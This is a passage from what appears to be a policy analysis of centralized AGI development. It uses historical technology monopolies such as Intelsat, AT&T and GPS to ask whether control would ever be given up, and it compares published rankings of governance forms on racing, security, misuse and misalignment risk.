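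## Checking whether control would ever be given up

Excluded powers, and the citizens of the country running the project, would have less to fear from a monopoly that was certain to end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the people in charge of an AGI project have a 2% chance each year of misusing it to take power. If their control ends after five years, the total chance of misuse is about 10%. If it has no fixed end, but they have a 5% chance each year of giving it up, the chance that misuse comes first is 29%. If the yearly chance of giving it up is only 1%, the chance that misuse comes first rises to 67%.

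Past monopolies over a technology are some evidence of how readily holders give up control. The table covers five monopolies and splits three of them into two entries each, because the holder lost different parts at different times.

| Control over | Holder | What ended it | How long it took | What the holder kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs | US government | A rival's success | Four years, 1945 to 1949 | Its bombs, and far more of them than its rival for years |
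| Civilian nuclear technology | US government | A law, after rivals had made progress | Eight years, 1946 to 1954 | Ownership of nuclear fuel until 1964, and the power to license reactors |
| Most of the votes in Intelsat | United States | A promised renegotiation | Nine years, 1964 to 1973 | Up to 40% of the votes, and an American manager until 1979 |
| International satellite links | Intelsat's members | Competition, a US law and the members' own choice | 37 years, 1964 to 2001 | Shares in the private company that replaced it |
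| The Bell System's patents | AT&T | Settlement of an antitrust suit | Seven years from the suit, 1949 to 1956 | Its telephone monopoly |
| The US telephone network | AT&T | Settlement of another antitrust suit | Ten years from the suit, 1974 to 1984 | Long-distance service, its equipment maker and its main laboratory |
| The internet's central list of names | US Commerce Department | Choice, under foreign pressure | 18 years, 1998 to 2016 | US law still governs the body that manages the list |
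| Accurate GPS positions | US armed forces | Choice | Ten years, 1990 to 2000 | The satellites, and the means to block the civilian signal in a region |

### An offer to give up the bomb

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly while it still had one. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the controls were working. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

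Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The talks had failed by 1948.

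Congress had meanwhile passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government ownership of all nuclear fuel and kept private companies out. A new act in 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and let the government share civilian technology with other countries. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so secrecy protected much less, and President Eisenhower wanted friendly countries to get their reactors from the United States. The 1954 act opened the part of the technology that rivals were already mastering, but the government did not give up any weapons under it.

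### Intelsat after 1969

Intelsat's founders agreed in 1964 on temporary rules that gave the United States a majority of the votes. According to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the governing committee had to recommend permanent rules by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the members were to aim for new rules by 1 January 1970.

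The conference opened on time, in February 1969, but the new agreement took effect only in February 1973. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had some 69 members by the time of the talks, and that they wanted an international organisation rather than one dominated by the United States. He thought one reason for the delay was the question of how far Washington would go in that direction.

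According to Forethought, Intelsat's new agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Comsat, the American manager, had to hand over that role by 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

*Article IX*, published by the Japanese space agency JAXA, sets out the permanent voting rules. A major decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could therefore no longer block a major decision alone. Even with 40% of the votes, it needed three other governors on a board of about 20 or more to withhold their support too.

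Intelsat's monopoly lasted longer. As satellites became cheaper, private companies wanted to compete, and in 1984 President Reagan decided that competition was in the national interest. *Telecommunications* (Hecker, 2005), testimony to Congress for its audit office, describes what followed. PanAmSat began launching satellites in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. Competitors complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits. Many of the national telephone companies that owned it also decided which satellite companies could enter their markets.

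Some of Intelsat's owners also came to see its status as a burden, because decisions among governments were too slow for a competitive market. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a private company, and in 2000 Congress passed a law to ensure it did so on competitive terms. According to a U.S. Senate report on an earlier version of the bill, the method was to deny Intelsat direct access to the American market until it had privatized. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, and its former investors received shares in proportion to their investments.

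### AT&T gives up its patents, then its network

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephone services and bought its equipment from its own factories. The government wanted the factories separated from the telephone companies and divided into three competing firms. But the Defense Department depended on AT&T's research. The department helped freeze the case during the Korean War, and the defense secretary later wrote that a break-up would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury".

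AT&T suggested licensing its patents. Under the 1956 settlement it had to license 7,820 of them free of charge and stay out of other industries, but it kept its factories and its network. Investors seem to have thought this was a good deal. In early 1954, during settlement talks, AT&T's shares rose to about 11% above the level expected from movements in the wider market.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares the freed patents with others that matched them in age, field and number of earlier citations. Over the next five years, other companies' new patents cited the freed ones 17% more often than the comparison patents. Start-ups and individual inventors cited them 32% more, and large, established companies only about 6% more. But innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, the industry the suit was about. AT&T's local companies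 still bought from its factories and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. The 2020 journal version also finds a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

An AGI project could make a similar concession by publishing the weights of its older models while keeping its chips, customers and newest model. Many companies would benefit, but none could challenge the project. An assessor should therefore not treat a promise to publish weights as a promise to end the monopoly.

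The government sued again in 1974. The Defense Department and the White House pressed the official in charge, William Baxter, to settle, but he insisted on taking the case to court. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms on 1 January 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that American patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19% (plausible range 7% to 31%) compared with similar technologies. AT&T's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but the company produced as many important inventions as before.

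The break-up of AT&T came 35 years after the first suit against it, and it is the only break-up in a century under the monopoly section of US antitrust law. In both suits the armed forces sided with AT&T because they needed what it made, and they would probably depend on an AGI project far more.

### Internet names and satellite positions

The US Commerce Department used to approve every change to the internet's central list of domains, such as .com and .uk. ICANN, a California nonprofit, has managed the list under contract since soon after it was founded in 1998. The department planned to hand over its role by September 2000, but in 2005 it said it would keep the role. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance strengthened foreign demands for a change. The department announced in 2014 that it would give up the role, as long as no government or intergovernmental body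 took its place. It did so in October 2016, despite opposition in Congress and a lawsuit by four states.

The department gave up little practical power. If it had tried to remove a country from the internet, other countries could have set up a rival list, and an internet with two lists would have worked worse for everyone.

The US armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of satellites. In 1990 they began deliberately blurring the civilian signal so that enemies couldn't use it to aim weapons, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the blurring within ten years, and he did so in May 2000. By then, civilian users could correct most of the error with signals from ground stations, and the armed forces had shown that they could block the civilian signal in a chosen region. The United States still controls the satellites,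 which is partly why Europe built its own system.

### What the pattern supports

None of these holders gave up a decisive advantage that it could easily have kept. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by building a bomb. AT&T faced a government that could have it broken up. The Commerce Department and the armed forces acted by choice, but they released powers that had become burdensome to use or easy to work around. Holders also tended to keep the most valuable part of what they controlled. Baruch's plan is the closest to an exception, but it shows that a holder may offer to give up an advantage on terms its rival won't accept.

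In the two cases where the holder chose to give up its power, doing so took ten and 18 years. Taken literally, those times suggest a 5% to 10% chance of release each year. With the 2% yearly chance of misuse assumed earlier, the chance that misuse comes first would be 17% to 29%. This estimate is probably too optimistic for AGI, because AGI would be worth much more than either of those powers.

Five monopolies are too few to give a reliable rate. They are also well known partly because they ended, so the list leaves out monopolies that are still in place. Every holder was American or, like Intelsat, depended on the American market, so the cases don't show what a holder would do in a country without independent courts or elections. The reasons for each release are also easier to see now than they would have been at the time, and few people in 1955 would have predicted that AT&T would lose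 its network in 1984.

Most importantly, none of these monopolies gave its holder the means to defeat every challenger. The bomb came closest, but the United States had only about nine bombs when Baruch made his offer, and it chose not to attack the Soviet programme. AT&T could keep competitors off its network but could not resist a court. We can therefore learn little from these cases about a holder whose AI could prevent rival projects and overpower the government.

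### Why an AGI holder would feel less pressure

In most of these cases, the holder needed people it couldn't replace. Satellites were useless to the United States in countries that didn't build ground stations. AT&T relied on about a million employees and on courts to enforce its contracts. A president needs taxpayers to fund the government, soldiers to obey orders and allies to provide bases and supplies.

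AGI could remove many of these needs. It could do the work of staff who might resign, earn enough to replace taxes and design weapons that need few soldiers. A holder that no longer needed people's cooperation could ignore their objections. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they still need engineers, police and foreign customers. Political scientists have long debated whether such governments face weaker demands for democracy. Some studies find that oil-rich countries are less democratic, while others find little effect when they follow the same countries over time.

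There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. AGI as defined here does cognitive work, so its holder would still need chip factories, power stations and people to do physical jobs, perhaps for years, and outsiders could demand concessions during that time. AGI might also create so much wealth that sharing it would cost the holder little, although this doesn't make it easier to imagine the holder giving up control.

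### Why the United States kept its 1964 promise

Only the Intelsat agreement bound the party in control by treaty to renegotiate that control. The United States could have stalled, because the agreement kept the temporary rules in force until the members replaced them. The American negotiators had wanted the temporary period to last as long as possible. Yet the United States called the conference on time and accepted worse terms.

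By 1969 the network was global, and the United States already had most of what it wanted. Forethought argues that the US government cared most about the early decisions, above all the type of satellite, because these determined whether the system would reach poor countries. Everyone had also expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States had agreed to weaker terms later in return for favourable terms early on.

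Breaking the promise would also have harmed US interests, because the United States had created Intelsat to win goodwill and any member could leave on three months' notice. Keeping the promise meant giving up fairly little, because the 1964 agreement required the new rules to protect existing investments, and Comsat stayed on as manager for another six years.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a promise that was sensible to keep in 1969 might not be after AGI. Suppose a shared system is worth 100 in total, and the new terms leave the holder with 40. If the system would be worth only 20 to the holder without its partners, the holder does better by keeping its promise. If AGI could do almost everything the partners did, going alone might be worth 90, and the holder would do better by breaking the promise unless it expected a penalty of more than 50.

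### A deadline five years after AGI

MacAskill's draft consortium treaty, published by Forethought, is also temporary. It requires permanent arrangements by a deadline of five years after AGI is developed or 2045, whichever comes sooner.

The deadline would fall when the holder was likely to be strongest. The other members' position improved each year after 1964, but after AGI each year could strengthen whoever controlled the data centres. Forethought recognises that the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for early control if American dominance grew over time. The partners would have more leverage at a conference held before AGI, because the host would still need their chips and researchers.

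The draft also doesn't state what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the temporary rules continued, as they did from 1970 to 1973, the country they favoured could gain by delaying. If the treaty lapsed, members would again be free to train their own frontier models, and racing could resume at a dangerous moment. A safer rule might let the project keep running its existing models but forbid it to train or use more capable ones until the members agreed. The country with the most votes would then lose more the longer it delayed.

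Someone must also decide that AGI has arrived. The draft leaves this to an expert committee if necessary but doesn't say who would appoint it. The draft's definition of AGI requires AI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A project could gain a decisive advantage before its AI met that standard, and could then argue that the five years hadn't started.

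Microsoft and OpenAI have faced the same problem. Under their contract, some of Microsoft's rights would have ended when OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any such declaration. MacAskill's 2045 limit avoids the problem with a fixed date, but many forecasters expect AGI well before then. An earlier fixed date would be harder to evade, and members could still vote to extend it.

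### Laws that expire

Congress could give a US government project an expiry date, which would make it harder for a president to keep the project against Congress's wishes. Either house could then let the project's legal authority lapse by refusing to renew it, whereas Congress would otherwise probably have to override a veto to end the project.

Congress often renews temporary powers. It passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. It let the act's wage and price controls lapse in 1953 but has renewed the act more than 50 times, mainly to keep the powers over contracts and materials. In 2001 it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

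Some temporary laws do end. A 1978 law let independent prosecutors investigate senior officials, and Congress allowed it to expire for good in 1999, after investigations had damaged presidents of both parties. So an expiry date works when enough legislators want the power to end. An AGI project that could help the majority party win elections would give many legislators a reason to renew its authority.

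The US Constitution contains a stricter version. Congress can't fund the army for more than two years at a time, a rule meant to keep the army dependent on elected representatives. Congress has kept renewing the money, but each new Congress has to decide whether to do so. The same limit would work on an AGI project as long as the project needed public money. The law would have to bar the project from spending what its AI earned, or its leaders wouldn't need Congress's approval.

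### Switches, keys and someone to take over

Kill switches and divided keys are better at stopping a project than at transferring control of it, because shutting down the data centres doesn't give anyone else the AI. But the threat of a shutdown can enforce a deadline. If the machines ran only while partner governments kept renewing their permission, each government could announce in advance that it would stop renewing on the renegotiation date unless there was a new agreement. The host would then have to negotiate or find a way around the switch.

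The threat to turn off the AI weakens as people come to rely on it. If a project ran the partners' hospitals, banks and air defences, turning it off would harm them as much as the host, and the host would know this. Partners could make the threat more believable by limiting it to new training or the most dangerous uses, and letting existing services continue. They would also have to keep the right to inspect the equipment, since a host with years to prepare could build data centres without switches.

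Divided keys protect only models that the host hasn't yet unlocked. The keyholders would therefore have the most leverage if the treaty required a separate unlocking for each major model, because a project that ignored the deadline could then use only the models already unlocked.

A handover also needs someone able to take over. AT&T's break-up worked partly because its local companies already had their own networks, staff and customers. A merged AGI lab would be harder to divide if all its researchers worked on one model in one set of data centres. The law could require the lab to keep two or three teams, each with its own chips and copy of the weights, that could become independent companies on the expiry date. This would give up some of the security gained by merging. But without such teams, legislators or partner states that wanted to end the monopoly would have to either leave it in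 place or lose the AI altogether.

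## Putting the four forms side by side

The last thing to estimate for each form is whether a monopoly would ever end. Several researchers have already ranked ways of developing AGI, though none used exactly these four forms.

### Barnett and Scher's ratings

Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios on four dangers. They use "misuse" to mean harm by malicious or careless people, such as terrorists who build a biological weapon with AI.

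| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings are their own and follow mainly from their descriptions of each scenario. A national project is rated low-risk for misuse because one organisation could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep the AI from spreading. It does badly on the rest because it would race, alarm China and give a few officials the means to seize power. They also list seven ways a national project could fail, from losing its lead to being unable to turn better AI into a decisive advantage. If each had an independent 10% chance, the project would fail slightly more than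 half the time.

Under light regulation, companies race one another, spies steal their models and some developers publish their weights. War is less likely because China sees ordinary business rather than a military programme. Hadshar and Davidson argue that several companies would spread power more evenly. Barnett and Scher are unsure, because they expect great economic inequality even then and a would-be dictator could still use extortion. Even a halt gets a medium rating for the risk of authoritarian rule, because governments would need central control of computing power to enforce it.

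Their prior beliefs explain why both racing scenarios rate "high" on losing control. They think loss of control is the default outcome if anyone soon builds AI far beyond human ability, and that alignment may take decades of research. If so, it would hardly matter whether China or the United States finished first. A three-step scale also hides differences. In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%, but many people would call both figures high.

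They do see one advantage in a national project. If the government later decided to halt development, it would have fewer developers to stop and could assign the project's staff to design the technology that enforces the halt.

### Rankings that depend on the forecast

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) ranks three strategies differently depending on how hard alignment is and how soon AI can replace a person at any remote job. In the first, a cooperative strategy, several developers work under regulation and build defensive technology before dangerous uses spread. In the second, the United States or a group of allies takes over the labs, formally or in practice, and tries to win the race. The third is a global moratorium. The table simplifies the results.

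| Time until such AI | Current alignment methods are enough | Experimental methods are needed | Fundamentally new methods are needed, or alignment is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | National or allied project | National or allied project, or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation with stronger oversight, or a project | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |

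If such AI is only about three years away, they think a moratorium may be necessary even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. The case for a national or allied project is also stronger if China won't negotiate in good faith, if AI improves very quickly once it can do research, or if AI helps attackers more than defenders.

The table assumes that the reader starts indifferent between the strategies, an assumption Martin and colleagues call unrealistic. Someone who expects a national project to cause a war should therefore oppose it less in the top row, but may still oppose it. Martin and colleagues also think a national project has the most dangers of its own. If someone subverted it or its AI turned out misaligned, no comparable developer would be left, and a country that has started an arms race can't easily stop it. Cooperation keeps the other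 two options open, so they suggest it as the default under uncertainty.

Their categories don't separate all the forms. A US government project and a consortium of allies are the same strategy in their analysis, and their cooperation category covers everything from an open market to a few favoured companies working closely with the government.

The forecast matters a great deal here. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* forecasts that AI far beyond human ability will arrive in 2030 unless governments step in, which puts the world in the top row. But it recommends that the United States and China act together to delay such AI until 2040, rather than race.

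### Belfield's seven properties

Belfield ranks a private project, a national one and a US-led project with allies on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding an adversarial race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. If all seven properties count equally, the private and national projects tie for second.

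Ranks don't show how large the gaps between the forms are. Ranking best on five counts also doesn't matter if the allied project never happens. Belfield's closest precedent for such a project is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid different shares and received different access. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Belfield ranks the national project worst on misuse, while Barnett and Scher rate its misuse risk as low, because they define misuse differently. Belfield means abuse by whoever runs the AI, including a threat to democracy, which Barnett and Scher count under authoritarian rule. Both rank the national project worst on that danger.

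### Why the authors disagree

The rankings in all three comparisons rest on their authors' judgement, not on surveys or war games. Other authors also disagree. Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger, MacAskill tentatively proposed a consortium, and Bostrom prefers private companies with worldwide shareholders. Most of the disagreement comes from three assumptions.

First, the papers use different baselines. Barnett and Scher compare a national project with lightly regulated companies, a situation they don't expect to last. Hadshar and Davidson expect regulators to control the worst racing between Western companies, so they expect a merger to help less.

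Estimates of the chance of misalignment also differ. Hadshar and Davidson put it below 10%, while Barnett and Scher think failure is the default. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers plans that assume different amounts of institutional support. According to a published abstract, he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% for the best-supported plan and 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. His range reflects how hard people try as much as who is in charge. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), social arrangements influence misuse more strongly than they influence a sudden AI takeover, which is another reason to expect the choice of form to affect power more than safety.

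Authors also differ over how well officials would run a project. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless or insecure project could do more damage to national security than the status quo. Martin and colleagues report that supporters point to NASA as a government body that took safety seriously. But NASA lost two space shuttle crews after managers discounted engineers' concerns. Suppose the baseline carries a 12% misalignment risk, a well-run project 8% and a badly run one 20%. The project is then safer than the baseline only if officials have more than a two-thirds chance of running it well.

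### The combined grid

The grid below gives the estimates for all four forms. Cells marked M are based on the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, cells marked H on past events, and cells marked J on judgement, including arithmetic on invented numbers.

| Form | Racing (chance of disaster in the model) | Security (chance of a theft of weights in a year) | Smallest sufficient group once AI does the work | Reaction of excluded powers | Would control end? |
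|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67% (M) | 23% (J) | 1 to 3 in any one company, with rivals able to resist (J) | Copying and theft, as now (H) | No monopoly to end yet (J) |
| US government project | 42% to 67% (M) | 3% or more (J) | 1 to 3, with the army and police under the same president (J) | The most dangerous, possibly war (J) | At best a 5% to 10% chance each year (H) |
| Consortium | 42% to 56% (M) | 3% to 24%, depending on the number of sites (J) | 1 to 3, or six governments if they truly share the keys (J) | Milder if it stays open to new members (J) | The United States kept a similar promise in 1969, when it had less to lose (H) |
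| Single private company | Low if it knows how far ahead it is, otherwise up to the baseline (J) | 5% or more (J) | 1 to 3 (J) | Theft, then the same as a US project if the state takes over (J) | AT&T's break-up took ten years from the suit (H) |
| Licensing cap, three companies | 61% (M) | 14% (J) | 1 to 3 in one company, 3 to 9 in all three (J) | The mildest, though China may catch up (J) | Congress took 40 years to end airline route licences (H) |

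The racing column treats all Chinese developers as one team. The baseline has five teams, four Western and one Chinese. A merger leaves two, and a cap with three licences leaves four. The earlier figure of 53% for three teams would apply to a cap with only two licences. All the teams know one another's capabilities, and enmity, meaning how bad each considers a rival's victory, starts at 0.5. The higher figure for a US project applies if enmity rises to 1, and the higher figure for a consortium applies if it rises to 0.75. These percentages are useful for ranking the forms but not as forecasts.

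Sixteen of the table's 25 cells rest on judgement, including every cell in the column on the smallest sufficient group. The evidence is therefore weakest on the main objection to centralization. The cells based on history also deserve caution, because every past monopoly was weaker than one over AGI could be.

### Changing one judgement at a time

The next table changes a single judgement in each row and leaves the others alone.

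| Judgement | If the answer is good | If the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Does China see the project as a threat and race harder? (chance of disaster in the race model) | No: US project and consortium 42%, cap 61%, baseline 67% | Yes: consortium 56%, cap 61%, US project and baseline 67% |
| Do the consortium's members truly share the keys? (smallest sufficient group) | Yes: six governments for the consortium, 1 to 3 people for the rest | No: 1 to 3 people for every form |
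| Can outsiders audit the single project? (chance of a disastrous release) | Yes: single project 5%, cap 7%, baseline 9% | No: cap 7%, baseline 9%, single project 10% |

A strong reaction from China moves the US government project from joint first to joint last on racing. The consortium keeps a small advantage over the cap, but only because the example assumes that China would fear a consortium less than a purely American project. If enmity rose to 1 for the consortium as well, its figure would be 67%, the same as the baseline. The cap's figure doesn't change, since a cap gives China little new reason to race.

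Truly shared keys would make the consortium the hardest form for a small group to misuse. Without them it would no longer be the hardest, though a seizure would still be easier to see than abuse inside a national project. Similarly, a cap loses its advantage if a president can revoke licences at will.

**Audit.** The last row uses the earlier example, in which each lab has a 5% chance of a disastrous release and four of those five percentage points come from a flaw all the labs share. If a project closed to outsiders is twice as accident-prone as an ordinary lab, it drops from first to last. The same applies to a dominant company or a consortium that shuts inspectors out.

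But this ranking depends on the difference in openness. If the competing companies were as closed as the single project, and secrecy doubled the chance of both the shared flaw and each lab's own mistakes, the risk would be about 17% for the baseline and 13% for the cap, compared with 10% for the single project. An assessor therefore also has to ask what auditors would see under the baseline. At the end of 2026, they still saw less than Anthropic and OpenAI had promised. If outside auditors had the power to act, staff who refuse an order could also report it to them.

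These judgements would tend to change together. A project that shuts out auditors is also harder for China to understand, so Chinese officials are more likely to assume the worst. Governments that hold real keys will insist on having their own inspectors inside, so the project would be audited. An assessor who expects a secretive US project should therefore assume the bad answer on both China's reaction and audit. That project would be no better than the baseline on racing, and worse on accidental releases than a project with open competitors.
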